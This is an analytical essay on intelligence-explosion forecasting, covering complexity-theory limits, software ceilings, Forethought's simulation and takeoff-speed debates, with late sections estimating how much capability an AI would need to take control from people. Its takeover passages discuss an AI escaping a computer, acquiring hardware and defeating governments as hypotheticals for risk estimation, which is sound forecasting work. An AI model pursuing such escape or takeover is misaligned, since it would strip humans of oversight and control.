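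Proving theorems is also on Gwern's list of tasks that are NP-hard or worse. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, once argued that because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, people who can make progress on them will always have work. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The general problem of finding proofs is as hard as ever, but AI still helped solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

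### Approximate answers

Approximation works extremely well in practice for the travelling salesman problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, which by 2007 was known to be within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. On a tour of 1,000 kilometres, that would be an error of less than half a kilometre, and a delivery company would be happy with a route that is 1% too long.

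The commenter replied that for some problems a good approximation is as hard to find as the exact answer. That is correct, and AI has been producing more results of this kind. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that an OpenAI model produced, includes a paper on how hard it is to colour graphs that need only three colours. In theory, such results weaken the argument that approximations are enough, but they too concern the worst case. Compilers, for example, have allocated memory for decades with quick rules of thumb that usually give good results.

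The most important example is learning. In the 2011 discussion, another participant argued that the central problem in AI is inductive inference (learning general rules from examples) and that nobody was near the best possible method. The commenter answered that many forms of inductive inference are NP-hard. Both were right. Finding the best settings for a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, is NP-hard in general. Developers instead start with random settings and make billions of small corrections until the network works well enough.

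Nearly all the progress in AI since that discussion has come from this approach. If NP-hardness were enough to prevent rapid improvement, it should have prevented the improvement of the past fifteen years. Human-level learning may have been easy to approximate and the next steps may be harder, but complexity theory gives no reason to expect the difficulty to begin at the human level.

### Constant factors

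Complexity theory usually ignores constant multiples so that its results don't depend on the details of a particular computer. An algorithm that takes 5n² steps belongs to the same class as one that takes 5,000n², although the second takes 1,000 times as long. But such differences can determine how many AI researchers a laboratory can run.

Factoring shows how much room the limits of algorithms leave for improvement. In December 2009 researchers factored a 768-bit RSA challenge number, a product of two large primes like those used in encryption. In February 2020 another team factored one of 829 bits. Both teams used the number field sieve, and by the standard formula for its running time, the larger number should take about six times as much work. Yet the first computation took the equivalent of almost 2,000 years' work by one processor core, and the second only about 2,700. Some of the saving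 came from newer processors, and some from better software and better-chosen settings.

The commenter had suggested that AI might find the known factoring methods to be near the best possible. That may be true of how their running time grows with the size of the number, but researchers still used them to factor larger numbers, through better engineering and faster hardware.

Constant-factor speedups help much less when a problem takes exponential time. If the work doubles with each extra address, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only 10 more addresses, because 2^10 is about 1,000. But running a trained AI model takes a predictable number of multiplications, which does not grow exponentially. Cutting that number lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so constant-factor speedups matter directly to the feedback loop.

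### What AI's discoveries changed in theory and in practice

In November 2026 an OpenAI model found a new algorithm for linear programming, one of the commenter's examples. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* says this solved one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The older polynomial-time methods are "weakly" polynomial, because they can need more arithmetic steps when the data has more digits. If the bakery changed the price of a loaf from 2.5 to 2.4999983, the guaranteed maximum number of steps would go up. The new algorithm is "strongly" polynomial, so the number of steps depends only on how many quantities and limits the problem has.

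The result shows that a major discovery was still possible in a subject that seemed finished, and that AI can make one. This weakens the claim that self-improving AI would find only marginal gains in well-studied algorithms.

A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming could have little practical effect. The ellipsoid method gave linear programming its first polynomial guarantee in 1979, yet it was much slower on real problems than the older simplex method, which had no such guarantee. Huiberts writes that real simplex programs are full of special tricks. One is to change the limits of the problem very slightly, which she and her colleagues had already proved makes the simplex method run in polynomial time. The data in practical problems also rarely have enough digits for the difference between weakly and strongly polynomial algorithms to matter much.

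The same release settled the second problem by proving a limit. The simplex method moves along the edges of a many-sided shape from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a reasonably short path of edges always exists. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running a public online collaboration on the question in 2010. The conjecture is false, so a simplex method that visits only exact corners cannot always be fast. But an AI that Huiberts consulted put the smallest shape in the proof at 10^(10^19) dimensions, far more than any real problem will ever have.

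A result from October 2026 affects the argument more directly. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is a common precise version of the claim that P differs from NP in a strong sense. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve satisfiability problems with three switches in each rule must grow exponentially with the number of switches. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) proved the hypothesis false. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and a model at OpenAI independently found a similar result.

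P may still differ from NP. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps for n switches would refute the hypothesis, but it would still need 2^100 steps for 10,000 switches, far too many for any computer. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when AI proved a related conjecture in algebra.

The refutation has no practical use yet. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that a problem must have at least 2^131071 switches or rules before OpenAI's algorithm does anything cleverer than try every combination. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Quantum computing, one of the exceptions the commenter had worried about, has produced a similar result. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that in theory undermines some newer forms of encryption, but its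 constant factors apparently make it impractical even on a large quantum computer.

These results weaken the 2011 argument, which relied on a strong separation between P and NP to keep AI from improving quickly. AI has now disproved the usual form of that separation, but no AI system has become more capable as a result, so the supposed limit was probably not holding AI back.

A proof that P = NP might change just as little because, as Basu and Sabin point out, it would not necessarily provide a method fast enough to use.

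### Limits on the basic operations

The commenter's case is stronger for the operations that computers perform most often. Current AI models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. Researchers began lowering this exponent in the late 1960s. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model found a method with an exponent of 9/4, then proved that no method can have a lower one.

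OpenAI also found the best possible growth rate for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, when the computer uses only simple linear steps. This is almost exactly what the commenter predicted, that a great deal of thought would lead to a very difficult proof that further progress is impossible. Both proofs came with better algorithms, but the table shows that the gains are modest at realistic sizes. The table also includes a recent, faster way to find the shortest network that connects a set of points, which three researchers developed from ideas GPT-6.2 Astra generated. Another recent advance in the table, from the *OpenAI Math Collection*, is a faster way to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

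| Problem | Earlier growth rate | New growth rate | Gain, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns | n^2.37 | n^2.25 | about 3 times |
| Fourier transform of a million numbers | n × log n | about n × √(log n) | 4 to 5 times |
| Cheapest network | n × α(n), where α(n) is at most 4 in practice | n | at most 4 times |
| Finding a given total among 100 numbers | 2^(0.5n) | 2^(0.49n) | 2 times |

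Constant factors could easily cancel gains of this size. Before constant factors are counted, the gain over the schoolbook method for multiplying matrices is far larger, because n³ is 1,000 times n^2.25 when n is 10,000. But earlier methods with exponents below about 2.8 had such large constant factors that nobody used them in practice.

Most gains in AI efficiency have come from needing fewer multiplications. The commenter would have been largely right if those gains had depended on finding faster ways to multiply matrices. A smaller model that performs as well as one twice its size needs about half as many multiplications, and developers have achieved such reductions through better network designs, data and training methods. Forethought's estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months covers years when methods for multiplying matrices hardly changed. No theorem gives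 the minimum number of multiplications an AI needs to do a researcher's job, so the distance from today's software to that limit has to be estimated in other ways.

### Speeding up part of a task

Another argument from the same period on LessWrong does not depend on P and NP. It calls the steady growth of computing ability the "curve of capability" and explains it partly by Amdahl's law, which limits how much a task can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a step takes 5% of the total time, making it infinitely fast leaves the other 95%, so the whole task runs only about 5% faster. On this view, even brilliant new algorithms rarely change the overall pace, because each one speeds up a small part of a larger job.

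Another participant, who worked in applied mathematics, replied that many breakthroughs had transformed the main part of a problem. In factoring, for example, the algorithm is the entire problem. The author answered that every such problem is itself a small part of a bigger one. The participant objected that one can always invent a bigger problem, but the original is still solved.

Amdahl's law applies to AI research. If matrix multiplication takes 90% of the time needed to train a model, making the multiplication three times as fast cuts training time to 40% of the original, but faster multiplication alone could never bring it below 10%.

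The law is weaker as an argument against automated research, because AI researchers could work on every part at once and move to whichever had become the bottleneck. They would get stuck only on parts they could not improve, which is why Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that later stall. The curve of capability is therefore another reason to take AI's poor judgement and the shortage of compute for experiments seriously, not a separate obstacle. Its author agreed that a practical method for solving NP-hard problems would defeat the argument, because it would speed up many parts of many tasks.

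### How well AI must do to matter

Naam's older essay includes a calculation that seems to show that a self-improving AI would design successors less intelligent than itself. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N², and that a human team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2. If the team's ability accounts for a mind of intelligence 1, the AI's doubled ability accounts for one of only √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of the AI's own level. Gwern replies that this cannot be right, since the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent. Designers start from what already exists, so the relevant effort is that of making the next improvement, and r measures whether that effort rises faster than ability.

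According to other replies, an AI could gain a lot from being only slightly better. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, with a 2016 chess program rated about 3358. Under the rating formula, the program would be expected to score about 94% of the points per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Similarly, a shipping company with a profit margin of only a few per cent could gain a large advantage by cutting its costs by 1% or 2%.

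Gwern also compares human and cat brains. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans went on to dominate the planet.

These examples matter more for whether an AI could take control than for whether its progress would accelerate. An AI might outplay every human opponent even if each improvement to its own software were harder than the last. It also wouldn't have to solve NP-hard problems to defeat people. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, has written that robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than ours. The participants on LessWrong noted that even for breaking into computers, no known encryption system depends on an NP-complete problem (an NP-hard problem that is itself in NP), and an attacker could exploit mistakes in the software instead.

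The commenter's conclusion that an AI would need better hardware is also a somewhat weaker objection now. In 2011 people often pictured an AI escaping from a single computer and having to take over a chip factory. Today companies run AI systems in enormous data centres and order more chips as fast as factories can make them. Many people would willingly help an AI get the hardware it needed, at least until they had reason to distrust it.

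### How far to lower the estimate

The limits of algorithms are a better argument against an intelligence explosion within hours than against one within a lifetime. An AI that rewrote its code overnight would probably depend on quick gains in standard operations, which often have little room left for improvement. Over years, AI could also find better ways to learn, design better chips and use many more of them.

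If NP-hard problems have been making AI research harder, their effect is already in the data on how much progress each doubling of research effort has produced. Someone who used those data to estimate the chance of acceleration, and then lowered the estimate because P probably differs from NP, would be counting the difficulty twice. Only a barrier that has not yet affected progress should lower the estimate further.

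Suppose someone gives acceleration a 60% chance, near the middle of the earlier range. A 5% chance that such a barrier lies close to the level of today's AI seems generous. Even that barrier might only halve the chance of acceleration, since a growing supply of chips could still drive progress. The estimate would then fall from 60% to 58.5%. The small chance that P = NP and that AI finds a practical algorithm raises the estimate slightly.

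This argument alone would bring the 60% below 10% only if someone were more than 83% sure that a nearby barrier stops acceleration completely, and nothing in complexity theory supports that much confidence.

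## Estimating how far AI software can improve before it reaches a ceiling

Complexity theory gives little reason to expect a barrier close to today's AI, but software cannot improve forever. No program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert, for example. AI software reaches its effective limit when it cannot get any more out of a given amount of compute. If that limit is just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research, self-improvement might accelerate for a few months and then stop, without producing anything far beyond human ability.

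The early growth of an explosion would reveal almost nothing about its ceiling. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord adds a ceiling, K, to the equation for exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

While ability A is small compared with K, the second term has little effect. When A reaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. If K is a million times the starting level, A can rise 10,000-fold before its growth rate falls by 1%. People measuring an explosion might therefore see no sign of a limit until it was nearly over.

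### What could stop an explosion

The highest ceiling on Ord's list is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, would lose some games from a bad enough starting position, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Resources probably set a lower ceiling. A mind that used all of the roughly 200 billion stars in the Milky Way might be more intelligent than one that used only the Sun, but spreading to the other stars would take a very long time.

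Other ceilings come from the way people build AI now. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use its compute inefficiently. Data could also be a limit, since written text contains little of the knowledge that people cannot put into words. An otherwise very intelligent AI might therefore be unable to learn certain skills. Self-improvement might also stall before reaching these ceilings, either because the AI that started it has some weakness or because each new system is larger and harder to improve than the last.

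An intelligence explosion that stopped at one of the lower ceilings would produce an AI well short of the near-perfect rationality that people who discuss such explosions often assume. Explosions that began with different AI systems might also end at different levels.

### From the first automated researchers to the brain, and beyond

Forethought estimated the distance to the effective limit by comparing the computation needed to train an AI as good as a human expert with the computation a brain does in becoming one. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, it does about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. Forethought assumed that a company would use about 10^28 operations to train the first AI able to do all AI research, which is 10,000 times as many, or four orders of magnitude more. Because both inputs are uncertain, Forethought gave a range of two to six orders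 of magnitude. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the gap for language models at very roughly 100,000-fold, which is within that range.

The brain is not a perfect learner either. The table lists the ways Forethought believed AI could learn more efficiently than a person.

| Limitation of human learning | Possible gain from removing it |
|---|---|
| The brain gets too little data for its size | 10–100,000 times |
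| Experts spend much of their lives on other things | 3–10 times |
| Teaching material could be much better | 3–300 times |
| Brain tissue cannot run some useful algorithms | 3–100 times |
| Nobody has all the genes that favour intelligence | 3–10 times |
| Evolution misses good designs | 3–30 times |
| People have to coordinate through language | 3–10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000, or four orders of magnitude, and the high figures to almost 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought reduced the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and it suspected that some of the gains overlapped. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

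The estimate for the brain's shortage of data has the most evidence. In 2022 DeepMind found that language models learn most efficiently when they train on about 20 pieces of text (each a word or part of one) for every adjustable connection. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections and, if it takes in one data point per second, receives only 10^9 data points in 30 years, or one for every 100,000 connections. If DeepMind's rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained on more data could match a brain while using about 30,000 times less computation. But brains may learn in a way that calls for a completely different ratio of data to connections.

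The reasons for expecting the other gains are sound, but they don't establish how large those gains would be. For example, a synapse adjusts itself using only local information, while training a neural network can adjust every connection based on the final error. This probably gives AI an advantage, but the comparison doesn't show whether it is a factor of 3 or 100. Forethought describes much of this part of the estimate as guesswork.

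Past progress is much smaller than these figures. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or slightly less than three orders of magnitude. Some of this progress cannot be repeated because, as Tadepalli points out, developers can remove the duplicated text from their training data or correct the balance between data and model size only once.

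The comparison with GPT-2 is not quite fair, though. It measures how much computation developers need to reach a fixed level of ability, and that amount can fall only so far, since nobody can train a capable AI with almost no computation. Forethought's range measures how much more ability developers could get from the same computation. Nobody has good historical data on this, so the 700-fold figure is only weak evidence against a high ceiling.

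### Running the simulation by hand

Forethought included the ceiling in a simulation of what happens after AI takes over all AI research. It assumed that 30 AI systems would replace each human researcher, and that each system would be as capable as the researcher but think 30 times as fast. Most estimates of the resulting speed-up in software progress ranged from 10-fold to 28-fold. Forethought used a more cautious median of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

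The simulation measures software by how much research it can do, so a doubling is any improvement as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers. Forethought assumed that software, measured this way, had recently doubled every three months. That is twice as fast as the six-month doubling of training efficiency, because better training also makes each researcher more capable. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling after automation takes 11.4 days.

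Two rules then produce the rest of the explosion:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

next r = current r − (starting r ÷ number of doublings to the ceiling)

Here p measures how much research speeds up when AI labour doubles. At the median value of 0.3, doubling AI labour makes research about 23% faster. Under the second rule, r falls steadily and reaches zero at the ceiling.

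With the median inputs, r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, or about 36.5 doublings, so each doubling lowers r by 0.033. The second doubling takes 11.4 × 2^(−0.05) = 11.0 days, and the same two rules give all the later rows.

| Doubling | r at its start | Time it takes | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 11 days |
| 2nd | 1.17 | 11.0 days | 22 days |
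| 3rd | 1.13 | 10.7 days | 33 days |
| 4th | 1.10 | 10.4 days | 44 days |
| 6th | 1.04 | 10.1 days | 64 days |
| 7th | 1.00 | 10.0 days | 74 days |
| 8th | 0.97 | 10.0 days | 84 days |
| 12th | 0.84 | 10.8 days | 126 days |
| 24th | 0.44 | 44 days | 378 days |

After six doublings, the software is 64 times as good as at the start, and r has fallen to almost exactly 1. The doubling time has fallen by only 12%, and progress begins to slow soon afterwards. In this typical case, nearly all the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump rather than the acceleration that follows.

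The number six depends on the conversion from orders of magnitude to doublings, and Forethought's paper is inconsistent about this. It treats an order of magnitude as one year of recent AI progress, and a footnote converts each year into four doublings. The ceiling would then be 44 doublings away in the median case and 64 at most. But the paper also counts ten years of overall AI progress as 20 years of software progress, or 80 doublings. Forethought reports that almost a fifth of runs got that far, which would be impossible with a ceiling at 64. Converting each year into eight doublings would fit the reported results better. The ceiling would then be 88 doublings away, and r would fall below 1 after about 15 doublings.

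Whichever conversion is right, r falls from 1.2 to 1, a loss of one sixth, a sixth of the way to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, r reaches 1 after 1.8 orders of magnitude. Three years of AI progress, or 24 doublings, take just over 12 months if the ceiling is 36.5 doublings away and about 7 months if it is 88 doublings away.

### The published results

Besides using median values, Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges: a speed-up between 2 and 32, r between 0.4 and 3.6, p between 0.15 and 0.6, and a ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude away.

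| Amount of AI progress, at the recent pace | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

Forethought puts the chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in ten years at about 20%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the original ChatGPT. Ten years of progress in one requires both a distant ceiling and returns that stay high until software is close to it. Forethought considers this plausible but unlikely. Thirty years in one would take about 30 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or a new approach to AI that made great progress without such a large increase.

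These chances apply only if AI has already automated all AI research and people do not slow it down with safety checks or regulation. They are somewhat too low because they assume a fixed supply of chips. Accounting for the time it takes to retrain models hardly changed the results. In a version where AI took over the research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, probably because that version also assumed higher returns and a more distant ceiling.

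### Moving the ceiling

The next table uses the same two rules and median inputs but varies the distance to the ceiling, counting each order of magnitude as 3.3 doublings.

| Distance to the ceiling | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain | Gain after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 112 days | never | 5.1 orders of magnitude |
| 11 orders of magnitude | 104 days | 245 days | 7.1 orders of magnitude |
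| 16 orders of magnitude | 102 days | 207 days | 8.5 orders of magnitude |

Moving the ceiling by ten orders of magnitude changes the date of the first 1,000-fold gain by only ten days, but it has a far larger effect on how much the software eventually improves.

Some critics think the range of 6 to 16 is too narrow. They ask why better teaching material could make learning at most 300 times as efficient, rather than 3 million times, when the known laws of physics hardly restrict the answer. Improvements of many orders of magnitude do happen. The cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, though transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the true uncertainty was larger than the simulation's. He reran it with a ceiling of up to 16 orders of magnitude above human learning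 instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points.

How r falls matters at least as much as where the ceiling is. Forethought assumes a steady decline, but says that returns might collapse much earlier or stay high until the last order of magnitude. If r stayed at 1.2 that long, software would improve by ten orders of magnitude in about seven and a half months. With the steady decline, it would improve by about seven orders of magnitude in a year. Nobody has data that could settle which is closer to the truth, because no field of software has come near its effective limit in a way that researchers could measure.

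### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Jacob Cannell takes a very different view, that evolution has already used up most of the room for improvement. He argued this on LessWrong in reply to Yudkowsky, who had said that the brain was about six orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than physics allows. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell reasons that if the brain is close to the practical limits, an AI would have to use up most of the possible improvements just to match it, leaving little room for a sudden intelligence explosion.

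The physical limit in question is Landauer's, which sets the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, or roughly 0.02 electronvolts. Computers erase bits all the time. For example, if a computer adds two numbers and keeps only the total, nobody can recover the original numbers from it, and the lost information has to leave the computer as heat.

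A brain uses about 20 watts. If it does 10^15 operations per second, each takes about 125,000 electronvolts. Cannell estimated that multiplying two small numbers the way the brain does takes a minimum of about 6,000 electronvolts, which would put the brain within a factor of about 20 of the limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that a digital circuit could in principle do the same multiplication for less than 0.32 electronvolts. On that figure, the brain uses about 400,000 times more energy than necessary.

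Most of the difference comes from engineering assumptions that physics doesn't require. Cannell assumed that the computer would represent numbers by signal strength, as neurons do, and would lose energy whenever it sent a signal along a wire. But data can be moved without that loss. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. In the discussion under the reply, Cannell said he had meant the limits for conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed that more exotic ones could eventually be more efficient.

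Experts whom Open Philanthropy interviewed also thought the brain was far from the physical limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist considers it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. The nerves that tell a leg to kick, for example, use far more energy than the limit requires for such a simple message. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit, and he expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limit.

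Even if Cannell were right about energy, his argument would have little bearing on software. An AI that finds a better way to learn needs fewer operations, however much energy each one uses. *Brain Efficiency* states that it does not directly address software efficiency. Cannell expects only limited software gains, largely because current AI has come to resemble the brain, as he predicted, but he calls this argument "softer and less quantitative".

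Energy efficiency is also a weak limit on total computing power. A brain has to run on 20 watts and fit inside a skull. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, so it could have far more computing power than any single brain even if its chips were no more efficient than a brain.

Cannell argued mainly against the scenario in which an AI rewrites its code and becomes vastly superhuman within days. His argument makes that less likely, because an AI on fixed hardware could not overcome the limits of its chips that quickly. But he expects progress to be smooth and "crazy transformative", leading to a singularity around 2048, so his position is compatible with AI going far beyond human ability within a lifetime.

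### Adding better chips and more of them

Over a lifetime, hardware can improve as well as software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated how far AI could raise effective compute by designing better chips and building more of them.

| Source of improvement | Room to improve, in orders of magnitude | Main delay in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | about three months to train a new model |
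| Chip technology | about 6 | many months to make the new chips |
| Chip production with energy collected on Earth | about 5 | years to build factories |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | about 9 more | not estimated |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy. The figure for chip technology assumes chips come close to Landauer's limit. Current types of silicon chips could improve by only about two orders of magnitude, while reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might improve by more than six.

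The software figure rests on much the same guesswork as Forethought's. The hardware figures have a firmer basis, because physicists know how much energy the Sun gives out and the minimum needed to erase a bit. But these figures don't show that anyone could build machines that get close to those limits.

Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves very quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. AI-designed chips and robot-built factories start a second explosion later, slowly at first. So even if the software ceiling is low, AI might still go far beyond people, but it might have to build a great deal of hardware first.

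### How much improvement a takeover would need

Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to take control from people. That depends on how well governments and other AI systems could resist, but we can consider what an AI could do after software gains of different sizes.

A thousandfold increase in effective compute improves AI about as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 did. If AI already matched the experts at an AI company, a gain of that size would probably make it a clearly superhuman researcher, but it might not make it capable of overcoming every army and government.

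Forethought uses an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a gain of six orders of magnitude might turn 30,000 AI systems into 30 million. The original systems would each be as able as a top expert and think 30 times as fast as a person. The new ones would think 120 times as fast as a person, and each would surpass a top expert by about three times the gap between a top expert and an ordinary one. Together they would do as much thinking in a day as 3.6 billion people, and much of it would be thinking that none of those people could do. That is a reasonable standard for "far beyond human ability", though a takeover might need less or more.

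Software might supply all six factors of ten, or chips might supply some of them. If software stalled after three, the world's AI computing power would have to grow 1,000-fold to supply the rest. Over 40 years, that means doubling every four years, much slower than it is growing now.

Software improvements of six orders of magnitude might still not be enough for an AI to take control if the gains were mostly in the narrow skills that improve software. The data ceiling could matter most for skills such as politics and military strategy, where an AI would get little useful feedback.

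A sceptic who accepted that AI progress would accelerate might give software alone a 35% chance of supplying six orders of magnitude. If software fell short, better and more numerous chips might have a 40% chance of making up the difference within 40 years, which brings the total to 61%. Multiplying by a 75% chance that the gains extend to the skills a takeover needs gives about 46%. Someone who found Forethought's range convincing might use 80%, 75% and 95% for the same three probabilities, which gives 90%. If the first two conditions hold, a reasonable range for the probability that AI has enough room to improve is about 45% to 90%.

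At the upper end of the range, software would supply the whole rise, which could take less than a year and happen inside one company. At the lower end, chips would have to supply half of it, so the AI would need mines, factories and power stations in many countries, and people would have years to notice what was happening.

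## Estimating whether one AI system would gain control

The control condition holds only if one AI system, or a group of systems that acts as one, takes power from people and can defeat anyone who tries to take it back. An AI could far surpass every human expert and still not meet this condition, because it might control nothing outside the data centre it runs in.

The AI would first need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, and would then have to use it against human wishes. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) treats these as separate questions in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A company whose AI reliably followed instructions might have such a lead and use it only to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

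### One project or the whole economy

Whether any AI gets that far ahead depends largely on where an intelligence explosion happens. Yudkowsky expected one inside a single project. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his prediction, from the 2008 debate, of a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours, ending with an AI that could quickly produce technology people would need decades to develop. He later said that an explosion lasting two years would support his argument just as well.

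His main reason was that scientists have invented better and better tools with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. An AI that could redesign its own mind would not have a fixed mind in this way. It could also learn from a small team and a large store of data, so it would need little from the wider economy.

Hanson replied that being able to change one's own design does not mean knowing how to improve it. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If rapid self-improvement could put a small group far ahead of everyone else, this team had an excellent chance of getting there. But its tools did not make it dramatically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and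 the team broke up.

In the same debate, Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. He said the gap widens when success depends on a few crucial design choices, or when each win brings more resources for the next round. It narrows when competitors copy leaked information, follow the same standards or buy from one another. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than earlier transitions mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added another, which was how quickly a competitor's output improves its own ability to compete. He thought this explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team did not.

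In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, Hanson argued that progress comes in small steps, citing the fairly smooth improvement in the best locomotives since about 1800. He considered a local explosion possible but less likely than many people thought. He also expected human-level AI to take at least another century, a forecast that now looks badly wrong.

In a later summary quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expected the world economy to go through a transition of about a decade, after which it might double every few months. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether that growth would be shared.

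So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected in this respect. The leading systems come from several large companies that buy chips from the same few suppliers and sell access to millions of customers. In October 2026, models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which suggests that neither company was far ahead. But neither had fully automated its research, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens after that.

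### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has since become the best-known defender of gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Christiano expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. People call this a "slow" or "soft" takeoff, although it would be very fast by ordinary standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

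Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it but already valuable. Economic history mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two, both before 3000 BC, a period for which output figures are largely guesswork.

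A gradual takeoff makes a single winner less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that companies would probably license copies of their AI for many uses, and that competitors would have time to catch up. Governments would also see what was happening and could act before any system became overwhelmingly strong.

Yudkowsky replies that smooth progress can have sudden effects. If an AI's IQ tripled every year, the rise from 5 to 15 would result in a minor research paper, but the rise from 66 to 200 would transform society. He also points out that only a modest amount of evolution separates human brains from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technology, so it left easy improvements unused for millions of years. He argues that AI companies, which try to make their products useful, would not miss such improvements for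 long.

Christiano's reply weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, but the growth in his economic test may come too late to be a warning. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI from changing the economy much until very late. World output is far from doubling in four years, even though AI already does a good deal of the work at AI companies. An explosion could therefore be gradual by a laboratory's measurements and still surprise most of the world.

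### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose laboratory A is six months ahead of laboratory B and automates its research first, which makes its progress 2, 5 or 10 times as fast as before. In the six months B needs to reach the point where A began automating, A makes progress that would previously have taken 12, 30 or 60 months.

Leaks and copying would reduce the gap. If B receives a share c of A's extra progress as it happens, and A runs s times as fast as before, the gap when B automates its own research is

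gap = 6s / (1 + c × (s − 1))

The table gives this gap in months of progress at the old pace.

| A's speed after automation | B learns nothing from A | B gets a quarter of A's extra progress | B gets half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 9.6 months | 8 months |
| 5 times | 30 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| 10 times | 60 months | 18.5 months | 10.9 months |

If half of A's extra progress reaches B, the gap stays below 12 months however fast A becomes. If software efficiency doubles every six months at the old pace, a 60-month gap makes A's software about 1,000 times as efficient as B's, while a 10.9-month gap makes it only 3.5 times as efficient. If B obtained a complete copy of A's system, the gap would close at once.

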